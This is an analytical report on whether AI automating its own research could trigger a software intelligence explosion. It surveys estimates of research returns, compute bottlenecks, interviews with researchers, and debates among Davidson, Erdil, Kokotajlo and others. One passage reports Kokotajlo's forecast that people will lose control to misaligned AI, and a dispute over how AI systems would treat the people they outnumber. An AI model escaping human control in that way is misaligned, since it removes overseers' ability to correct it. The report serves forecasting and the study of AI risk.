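He described it as a loop in which compute is fixed and data is roughly fixed, apart from what AI generates. Better AI systems use those resources so much more efficiently that progress speeds up further progress for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out, with perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to justify high credence in this. He put the chance of it happening over the next three years at 10–20%, and thought Kokotajlo would put it at over 50%.

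Erdil's definition excludes an acceleration that made software ten times as efficient and then faded, so his 10–20% estimate allows for a much higher chance of a brief burst of progress. It also allows for r to start above 1 at the moment of full automation and then fall below 1 too soon for a long runaway.

Kokotajlo's higher figure depends on two steps. AI research must first be fully automated, which he thinks might happen in 2028 or 2029 rather than 2027, and progress must then accelerate greatly. For the combined probability to exceed 50%, each step has to be more than 50% likely, and at least one more than about 71%. If both were 75% likely, the combined probability would be 56%. The disagreement could be about either step. Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation suggests that some of it is about the first, although a software explosion would itself bring that date forward.

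Neither man thinks the gap between their probabilities is huge. To move from 20% to 50%, Erdil would need evidence four times as likely to appear with an explosion coming as without one. Starting from 10%, the evidence would have to be nine times as likely. One or two striking results could provide evidence that strong.

Erdil and Kokotajlo also agree that, on either estimate, society has to face how far AI might transform the world and needs a sensible plan. They also think antagonising China is a mistake if making superintelligence go well will take a global treaty. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, whereas Kokotajlo expects people to lose control to misaligned AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. They also disagree about how well AI systems would treat people they far outnumber and outthink, and about how reassuring it is that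 today's systems mostly seem nice. Their forecasts for 2027 are further apart than one would expect from their probabilities, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year and Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game.

Erdil said that the same belief in the software loop separates him from Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano argued in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Anyone who thinks AI must first learn a great deal from the outside world will doubt that, no matter how much progress software research yields.

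### What AI researchers told interviewers

Unlike Kokotajlo and Erdil, most AI researchers have not spent years on these questions. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, and three worked elsewhere in industry. Nine were academics, from PhD students to professors, and two worked at nonprofits.

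Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 expressed some doubt about explosive growth on technical grounds, so at least 11 of those who named the risk also had such doubts.

Researchers raised compute as a possible constraint in 11 interviews. Some considered it an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Five mentioned the quality or quantity of data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and both optimists and skeptics often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two researchers thought AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. One PhD student pointed out that most research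 ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, whereas models tend to learn what is typical.

The researchers' views differed largely by employer. Those at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. But one professor saw nothing to stop AI from doing the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and easy to observe.

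Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss an intelligence explosion. Academics had decades of broken promises about AI in mind, and one said that anyone who raised the idea risked looking like a crackpot. Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, which gain from exaggerating what their systems can do. This makes it hard to tell how much of the company researchers' confidence comes from better information.

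The interviews are a poor guide to how many researchers hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found ten of their 25 participants through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. They read out a definition of an intelligence explosion that mentioned both ever faster improvement and "exponential growth", but steady exponential growth would not count as an explosion in the sense used here. The interviews also took place before AI's mathematical successes of 2026, which have changed at least Patel's mind.

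### Where the two sides part

Seven disagreements account for most of the distance between proponents and skeptics.

- On returns, proponents think that doubling cumulative research input would more than double software efficiency even with AI doing the work, while skeptics expect ideas to get harder to find too quickly for that.
- On compute, they dispute whether millions of AI researchers could find ways round a fixed supply of chips for experiments or would spend their time waiting for results.
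- On research taste, skeptics doubt that AI will soon choose research directions as well as the best people do, and the two sides also disagree about how much better choices would speed up progress.
- On scale, the dispute is over whether improvements that researchers find in small, cheap experiments still work in the largest training runs.
- On data, proponents expect AI to learn much of what it needs from material it generates itself, whereas skeptics think it will need new information from the world.
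- On ceilings, estimates differ enormously over how much better software could get on today's chips before it reached a limit.
- On where AI's effects come from, one side expects the largest changes to follow from automating AI research, and the other from automating work throughout the economy.

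## Whether software research yields enough to sustain itself

A software explosion requires r above 1. For now, researchers can estimate r only from the record of human research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research input. It is hard to decide what counts as better software and as research input, and defensible choices give estimates from about 0.3 to about 4.

### Chess engines and image recognition

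In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for five kinds of software. Erdil is the skeptic who later debated Kokotajlo. Their summary, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, puts the most weight on computer chess because the records are unusually good. Whenever developers improve Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, they estimate how much stronger it has become. Erdil and his co-authors converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% interval of about 0.53 to 1.12.

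The number of tests measures experimentation more than thinking. If each test took less effort over the years, the number of tests grew faster than total effort, and the estimate of 0.83 is too low.

For the other four fields, the researchers knew only the average rate of improvement over several years. They used the number of people publishing in each field as a measure of research input.

| Field | What improved | Research input | Central estimate of r |
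|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Computing time for a given playing strength | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | Speed of the software | Authors | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Compute needed for training | Authors | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Amount of practice needed | Authors | 1.6 |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | Speed of the software | Authors | 3.5 |

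All four estimates are above 1, but none clearly so. Each also rests on a single growth rate for its field, so nobody can check whether the standard equation fits the data. The image-recognition estimate is about training and the reinforcement-learning estimate is about data, so neither measures how efficiently AI runs.

Software research looks unusually productive. Epoch AI estimated an r of only about 0.25 for the whole American economy. It concluded that a software explosion was possible but that the data were not strong evidence for one. Hardware had been improving about as fast as software and may have driven some of the software progress.

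Forethought read the same estimates more optimistically and arrived at a figure above 1. It gave most weight to image recognition because that field has more in common with frontier AI than chess does. Epoch AI had put more weight on the quality of the data, which led to a figure just below 1.

Forethought also made a much rougher estimate for algorithms in general. On problems with large datasets, the typical class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. The ratio of these rates suggests an r of 4. Forethought advises treating this figure with great caution, since jobs and degrees are a poor measure of how many people were improving algorithms.

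### From a measurement to a forecast

Davidson and Houlden put r at 1.2 when AI takes over the research, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson has explained how he gets there from the image-recognition figure of 1.4, with adjustments much like Forethought's:

- He doubles 1.4 to 2.8, guessing that one doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of AI researchers.
- Improvements made after training raise the figure to about 4.
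- The lack of growth in experiment compute lowers it to 3.
- The lack of new scales of computing to exploit lowers it again. OpenAI had measured image-recognition progress at a fixed level of performance and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with nine months in Epoch AI's data. Multiplying by 9/16 gives 1.7.
- He subtracts 0.5 because he expects diminishing returns to get steeper by 2030, as software approaches its limits. That leaves 1.2.

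The result is close to the original measurement only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. The first adjustment matters most. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that a doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to 1.7 doublings of the workforce, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. If it were equivalent to only one doubling, the remaining adjustments would bring the result to about 0.6.

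Davidson and Houlden think there is a roughly 60% chance that progress will accelerate after the initial jump. This follows almost directly from their range for r, which runs from 0.4 to 3.6. If they treat equal percentage changes in r as equally likely, 58% of that range lies above 1. The 60% therefore summarizes their judgements about the individual adjustments, most of which nobody has measured.

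### Counting papers and counting company inputs

None of the 2024 estimates covered language models. Ho returned to the question in 2025 with Parker Whitfill, using two methods. The first again used published papers as research input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists their results as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for image recognition (range 0.73 to 2.09). Chan and colleagues based their calculation of a tenfold acceleration on these figures and a similar one for reinforcement learning.

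Published papers are a poor measure of the work that goes into training a frontier model, so Ho and Whitfill also looked at what OpenAI had put into research since late 2022. Their second method uses this formula:

r = g_A / (s · g_K + (1 − s) · g_L)

Here g_A is the growth rate of software efficiency, g_K that of compute and g_L that of staff. Compute is weighted by s, its share of research spending, because a company that spends well shifts money between chips and people until an extra dollar is equally useful in either place. If compute then takes two thirds of the budget, 1% more compute adds about two thirds of a percent to total research.

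Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute had grown at a rate of 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85, while software efficiency had grown at 1.1. These are continuous growth rates, so 1.3 means multiplying by 3.7 each year, 0.85 means multiplying by 2.3, and 1.1 means tripling. They guessed that compute's share was between 0.59 and 0.75 and used 0.67. The calculation is then:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

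For language models, then, changing the measure of research input halves r and takes it from well above the threshold to just below it.

Even 0.96 is too high for a software explosion, because it describes a period in which compute was growing. Ho and Whitfill worked out what would happen with fixed compute if the two inputs combine in what economists call the Cobb-Douglas form:

F = K^s · L^(1−s)

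K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labour. In this form extra labour always helps, but when the compute share s is 0.67, doubling labour raises total research by only 26%. The effective value of r is therefore 0.33 × 0.96, or about 0.32. If λ = 1, each doubling of software would take about 1.6 times as long as the one before. The same reduction lowers the language-model estimate based on paper counts from 1.89 to about 0.6. At this compute share, progress would keep accelerating only if r started above 3.

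The reduction assumes that better software doesn't allow the same chips to run more useful experiments. If the compute needed per experiment fell as quickly as the number of AI researchers grew, both inputs would grow together and the effective value would return to 0.96. The dispute over a fixed supply of compute is largely about which of these two assumptions is closer to the truth.

### Faster progress in 2026

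The growth rate of 1.1 comes from a study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The highest comes from Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026) and covers every stage of training. The table applies Ho and Whitfill's formula to each estimate, keeping their figures for compute and staff.

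| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Effective r with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 3.5 times | All stages, 2025 estimate | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| 10 times | All stages, 2026 estimate | 2.0 | 0.66 |

If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, r would be well above 1, but its effective value with fixed compute would not be. That would require growth of about 33-fold a year.

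The last row combines a new figure for progress with old figures for research input, but research input has also been growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If growth in total input has sped up as much as progress has, r has not changed.

The formula may also give too low a value when progress is accelerating, because it assumes that growth in research input only keeps the pace of progress steady. If the pace is rising, the same research is achieving more than the formula reflects. Correcting for this would require a good measure of how much research AI now does, which nobody outside the AI companies has.

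### Splitting progress between labour and hardware

How much compute contributed to past progress matters as much as how fast that progress was. In early 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate this contribution by asking how much researchers would slow down with less compute. He guessed, partly from a few poll answers, that people working on AI capabilities would be about 2.5 times slower with a tenth as much. Since 10 to the power 0.4 is about 2.5, this gives compute a weight of 0.4, well below Ho and Whitfill's 0.67.

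Greenblatt estimated that hardware had been growing fourfold a year and software efficiency three- to fourfold. Staff had roughly tripled each year, but he thought that average quality had fallen and that larger teams lose some effort to crowding, so he treated the net effect as equivalent to the same staff working 1.6 times as fast. After correction of an error in his first calculation, 3.5-fold growth in efficiency gives an r of 1.5 and an effective value of 0.9 with fixed compute. With fourfold growth, the effective value is 0.99.

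Most of the gap between 0.9 and Ho and Whitfill's 0.32 comes from the weight given to compute. Using their weight of 0.67 in Greenblatt's calculation lowers his result to 0.38. If he had guessed that researchers would be three times slower instead of 2.5 times, his result would fall to about 0.7. Neither weight rests on strong evidence. Spending shares show what companies believe a little more compute is worth, and Greenblatt's figure is a guess about a cut that no company has made.

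Davidson told Greenblatt that he was undervaluing smarter AI. If each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of AI labour, as Davidson assumes in his own estimate, the figure of 0.9 becomes 1.8. The exchange raised Greenblatt's probability that a software explosion was feasible from 50% to about 60%.

### What the records leave out

Ho and Whitfill are among the strongest critics of their own estimates. Ideas spread between fields, so counting only papers on language misses some of the work behind language models. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to research on images. But adding every paper on images would count a lot of irrelevant work.

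Counting only OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out academic research that its employees read and use. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the growth rate of research input and raise r. How much it should count depends on whether academics' ideas work in frontier models, which academics can rarely afford to train.

The data on software progress are no better. The estimates assume that software improved at a constant rate, because researchers had only an average over several years and no good year-by-year record. Progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An average can't show such a change, or whether r has been falling as the easiest ideas run out.

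Most models of the loop represent progress as growth in the number of AI researchers, although the usual fear is that AI will become smarter. An unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little. Accounting for intelligence could raise r, but it could also lower it, because intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute.

The standard equation relies on data from much slower growth and sets no limit on what extra researchers can add, and these weaknesses affect every estimate of r. The economist Philip Trammell has suggested an equation in which the current state of software sets such a limit, but it is harder to estimate from the available data. Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now be more informative than further analysis of historical data.

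### Capability and efficiency

In the standard equation, enough weak researchers equal one strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks, which includes doing them better as well as with less compute.

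A software explosion needs both to improve quickly. If AI becomes more efficient but learns few new tasks, people doing the remaining tasks hold up everything else. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work. The two conditions are:

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

λ and β mean the same as in the standard equation. When AI technology improves by 1%, the work done per unit of compute rises by η% and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. Tadepalli assumes σ is below 1, so neglected tasks hold research back. AI never learns every task in this model, but progress can still accelerate if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough.

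The left side of the first condition is close to the usual r. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth into a rate of 0.92 a year and divides it by staff growth of 0.86, which gives 1.07. The four estimates vary widely. The yearly rate is 1.36 when estimated from falling prices for running open models, 1.15 from pretraining data, and 1.07 from image recognition. The fourth estimate, which counts only improvements that help equally at every scale of training, is just 0.10 a year.

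Tadepalli measures capability using METR's data on the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. The times that people needed for 96 test tasks suggest that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the remaining human work. This puts the left side of the second condition at 3.45, well above 1. But the estimate depends on the tasks that took people more than four hours, and there were only 15 of them. Including all tasks over one hour lowers the result to about 1.4.

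Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in 7%. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

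Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion. The simulations leave out experiment compute, which cut Ho and Whitfill's figure from 0.96 to 0.32 when they included it. Just counting its past growth as part of research input, as they did, lowers Tadepalli's 1.07 to 0.80. The model also leaves out a possible cause of faster progress, because it would count AI that chose research directions far better than any person only as an efficiency gain on that task. The result about efficiency is more robust than the 49%, because efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations.

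### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how far today's loop is from sustaining itself. They calculate its strength by multiplying the return to research by the effect of better AI on research and by the effect of better algorithms on AI. The result has to exceed 1 for the loop to sustain itself.

They take the return to research to be about 1, because software efficiency and research input had both been roughly tripling each year. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling effective compute raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. From this they calculate that the loop sustains itself if a one-point improvement raises research productivity by at least 15%.

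Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since said that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That works out to a 9% productivity gain per point, short of the 15% needed. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would mean the loop is even weaker, but they expect the effect of each point to keep growing.

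Their conclusion depends heavily on the return to research, r. If software efficiency now grows tenfold a year while research input still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point. The engineers' figure would then be enough for a self-sustaining loop, but a twofold gain in productivity, which comes to 4.4% a point, would not. Uncertainty about r therefore makes it hard to tell how close the loop is to sustaining itself today, as well as to predict the future.

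METR tested more directly what research by AI yields by having AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people had already spent a long time making faster to train. Human contributors had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run on one small model, and better agents might do much better. Still, every estimate of r from the historical record assumes that AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns as people, but on this task the agents' returns diminished much faster.

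## Whether a fixed supply of compute would hold research back

Machine learning researchers rarely know whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, and training takes compute. Skeptics therefore expect a company with millions of automated researchers and a fixed stock of chips to have far more ideas than it can test. This is why Ho and Whitfill's value of r fell by two thirds when they held compute fixed.

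Proponents can answer that automated researchers would choose and design experiments so well that research would still go very fast. But ideas get harder to find, so each new one takes more experiments than the last. Once the researchers were getting as much as they could out of every chip, progress would slow again.

In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading AI companies considered the scenario that Davidson and Houlden also used, in which a company has 900 times as much cognitive labour. They thought compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. But a bottleneck that limits research to five times today's pace is very different from one that limits it to a thousand times, so both sides have used a formula from economics to estimate the limit.

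### How the formula caps the pace of research

The formula combines the two inputs to research:

F = (αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is cognitive labour, K is experiment compute and F is the research input they produce together, all set to 1 at today's levels. The weight α applies to labour, so today 1% more labour adds about α% to research input and 1% more compute adds about (1−α)%. The exponent ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ).

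If ρ is above 0, σ is above 1 and the inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. At ρ = 0 the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas form that Ho and Whitfill used, where extra labour always helps but at a discount. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements and research has a maximum pace. L^ρ then shrinks towards zero as L grows, which leaves

F = (1−α)^(1/ρ) · K

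With equal weights and ρ = −0.2, this comes to 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's level, so even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed research up at most 32-fold. The table gives the pace for other values, assuming the pace of software progress is proportional to research input (λ = 1).

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
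| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No cap |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The cap is very sensitive to both ρ and the weights. At ρ = −0.2, Ho and Whitfill's compute weight of 0.67 lowers the cap from 32 to about 7, while Greenblatt's weight of 0.4 raises it to about 98.

Research would stop accelerating long before it reached the cap. With ρ = −0.2 and equal weights, 1% more labour adds 0.5% to research input today, but only 0.39% after labour has grown tenfold and 0.2% after it has grown a thousandfold. Under the standard equation, progress accelerates only while r multiplied by this number is above 1, where r is the value before adjusting for scarce compute. So r has to be above 2 at the start, above 2.6 after tenfold growth in labour and above 5 after thousandfold growth.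 The highest estimates of r are around 4. If the formula is right and better software does not reduce the compute that experiments need, full automation with ρ = −0.2 would bring a roughly tenfold jump in the pace of research, and the pace would then fall.

### Values from the rest of the economy

When Epoch AI raised the objection in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, nobody had measured ρ for AI research, so it looked at other industries. It cited a 2014 estimate by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who put σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI concluded that complementarity this strong would make a software explosion stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

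Davidson couldn't tell how Epoch AI had arrived at that figure. One possible derivation uses the acceleration condition. A σ of 0.7 means a ρ of about −0.43, and with equal weights r would have to exceed 2 at the start and 3.7 by the time labour had grown tenfold for progress to keep accelerating. Few estimates of r are high enough for acceleration to last through even the first tenfold improvement.

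Epoch AI gave two other reasons to expect a bottleneck. Experiment compute and software efficiency in AI were both growing three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other kinds of software, which suggests that experiments matter. And software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools had already automated much research work without any dramatic acceleration. Neither observation gives a value for ρ. Compute and software could have grown together because the same investors were paying for both, and the automation fell far short of replacing researchers. Epoch AI acknowledged that the evidence was poor and that σ in AI research might be 1 or higher, but argued for treating a software explosion as unlikely by default.

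### Davidson's replies

Davidson answered in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calling the shortage of compute the best objection to a software explosion. He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap research at between 2 and 100 times today's pace. He thinks AI research is more flexible than those estimates imply.

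Davidson first argues that the economic estimates are weak evidence about AI. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also tend to cover short periods. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers has nowhere to put them, but over decades it can reorganise, and long-run data fit a ρ of about 0. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think very fast could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

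This is a good reason to distrust a figure from manufacturing, but it doesn't show that the true figure is higher. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range with any value of ρ, including the ones Davidson prefers. Reorganising research may also require experiments. To show that labour can in principle replace compute entirely, Davidson imagines AI systems working through a neural network's calculations in their own reasoning. But those systems would run on the same chips, and would surely need far more computation than the experiment itself.

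His next reply is that the estimates cover adding more workers, not making them smarter or faster. In a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times, though none of them has seen such a company. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, even unlimited labour would speed up progress only 5.7 times, so if the guess is roughly right, manufacturing is a bad model for AI research. Part of the gain presumably comes from choosing better experiments, which works like having more compute and so raises the cap.

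Davidson's most important reply is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a way of getting them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of AI researchers. When both inputs double, F doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the cap rises as fast as the software improves.

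Skeptics can argue that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, for example those using 1% of a company's compute. Better software doesn't allow more of these, because a company with a fixed stock of chips can run at most 100 of them at once. Davidson doubts that researchers need experiments this large, since they may be able to learn enough from much smaller ones. He also points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed.

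That argument is weaker for individual companies than for the world. A reader of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* on the online forum LessWrong noted that a company spending $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still run 500 experiments at a thousandth of the model's scale for half its cost. The number of near-frontier experiments at each leading company may have held steady. Davidson thought it had probably fallen, but wasn't confident. Research staff also grew over the decade, and their extra work could have hidden a shortage of experiments.

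He also works backwards from the maximum pace of progress that each value of ρ implies. He finds a maximum below ten times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, because abundant labour could do so much to improve experiments and optimise every part of the system. A washing-machine factory has few comparable options. He infers that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. But the two sides disagree about the maximum pace itself, and his figures rest on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. He accepts that a skeptic could insist that the maximum is low.

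Finally, Davidson returns to improvements that need little compute, such as better tools for existing models. The formula assumes that research is limited by its weakest part, whereas Davidson thinks one good route to progress would be enough. That route would have to keep producing gains, though. If better tools and prompts gave a tenfold gain and then no more, researchers would again have to wait for training runs.

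Forethought's earlier report assumed ρ was 0, which Davidson now thinks is probably a little too high. He argues that values between −0.2 and 0 make little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, so a shortage of compute would probably affect only the late stages of an explosion. But the difference is already substantial at 1,000 times the labour, when research runs at 32 times today's pace if ρ is 0 and ten times if it is −0.2. Overall, he gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree about the conclusion.

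### Bob and the abacus

A LessWrong commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gave another argument against the formula. The commenter imagined a world with as much AI compute as ours but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as the median employee at an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. Using the same formula with ρ = −0.4, Bob could conclude that billions of superintelligences would make AI progress only a few times faster. Yet today's AI companies, the commenter argued, are staffed by ordinary people and obviously make progress far more than a few times faster than Bob would.

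Bob wrongly assumes that labour and compute matter equally in his situation. Davidson makes the same assumption about today by setting α to 0.5. The commenter thought it would be an astonishing coincidence if that were true now, since compute has been growing much faster than labour. The argument also works in reverse, because a company with today's staff but only one person with an abacus for a computer could use the formula to conclude that modern chips would hardly help.

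Davidson replied that he could justify the assumption for today, because companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers and researchers keep asking for more compute, so both labour and compute must be valuable at the margin. Bob, by contrast, would have more compute than he could ever use, so he would know that labour was his bottleneck.

A calculation supports Davidson on this point. Suppose a company has a thousand median researchers, labour and compute matter equally to it, and ρ is −0.4. Bob then supplies one ten-thousandth of its labour. Under the formula, his research runs at about one two-thousandth of the company's pace, and adding labour could eventually make it more than 10,000 times faster. So the formula gives a sensible answer about Bob when the weights are set correctly. Setting them for today's companies requires finding out how much labour and compute each matter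 at the margin, and the estimates of compute's weight that Ho, Whitfill and Greenblatt used differ widely.

The commenter's stronger argument was historical. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet started the deep-learning boom, while labour has grown by three or four at most. If the two were strong complements, extra compute should by now be almost worthless for lack of labour, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it, which they plainly aren't. Davidson found this compelling and moved further towards values of ρ above −0.2.

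It is less of a problem for skeptics who think the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because the number of such experiments has changed much less. A reader of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* made the same point by imagining that nobody had ever been allowed to run an experiment bigger than AlexNet, in which case more compute might have stopped helping long ago.

Greenblatt and Lifland present a related thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They argue that anyone who expects a company with the same compute but fewer researchers and less time to make much less progress should also expect many more, faster AI researchers to make much more. Otherwise, the benefit of extra labour would have to run out at about the level that human staff happen to have reached. Davidson considers this kind of argument the strongest against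 the near-frontier version of the objection, but not decisive.

The symmetry is only approximate. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, a tenth of the labour makes research about four times slower, while ten times the labour makes it 2.4 times faster. These effects are close enough in size that people relying on intuition could easily mistake one situation for the other. For a thousandfold change in labour, the slowdown and the speedup could be far apart, so intuitions about slow companies are a poor guide to that range.

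### Data from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) set out to measure σ at AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations, covering DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023.

Their method relies on prices. Compute has become far cheaper relative to staff, and a company that wants the most research for its money will respond by using more compute per employee. The size of the response shows how easily compute can replace labour:

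ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

In this equation, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If σ is 1, compute per employee grows exactly as fast as the price of compute falls relative to the wage, so compute's share of the research budget stays the same. If σ is greater than 1, that share grows as the relative price falls.

When Whitfill and Wu used total research compute for K, they estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. The estimate is high because the companies had increased their compute so much that it took up a growing share of spending even as it got cheaper.

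They then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, calculated as its research compute divided by the compute it used to train its models. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At σ = 0, the inputs are perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

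The results differ because the prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute became much cheaper, but an experiment at near-frontier scale became much more expensive because models grew faster than the price of compute fell. Companies kept paying for these experiments and spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as buyers do when they can't find a replacement.

The near-frontier estimate has a serious weakness, which Whitfill and Wu point out. Their only figure for how companies divide their compute comes from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and all the variation in experiments per employee comes from the number of employees. If the true ratio changed much, the estimate could be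 badly wrong.

The other data are rough too. Headcounts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. One critic calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at about $30 million, but the company spent around $1 billion. If the estimates were off by the same proportion every year, σ wouldn't be affected, but nobody knows whether the proportion was constant.

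Whitfill and Wu don't say which version is right. The version that uses total compute has better data. But adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer completely, which should not have happened if that version described research correctly. The estimate of 2.58 is also not very stable. It falls to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onwards, and the standard error of 0.67 leaves room for values well below 1.

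### Does better software make experiments cheaper?

Whitfill and Wu also worked out what σ would mean for an explosion, and Davidson disagreed with the result. They write the law of motion as

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

This is the standard equation with φ in place of 1 − β and θ as a constant. As software improves, each percentage gain gets harder to find if φ is below 1 and easier if φ is above 1.

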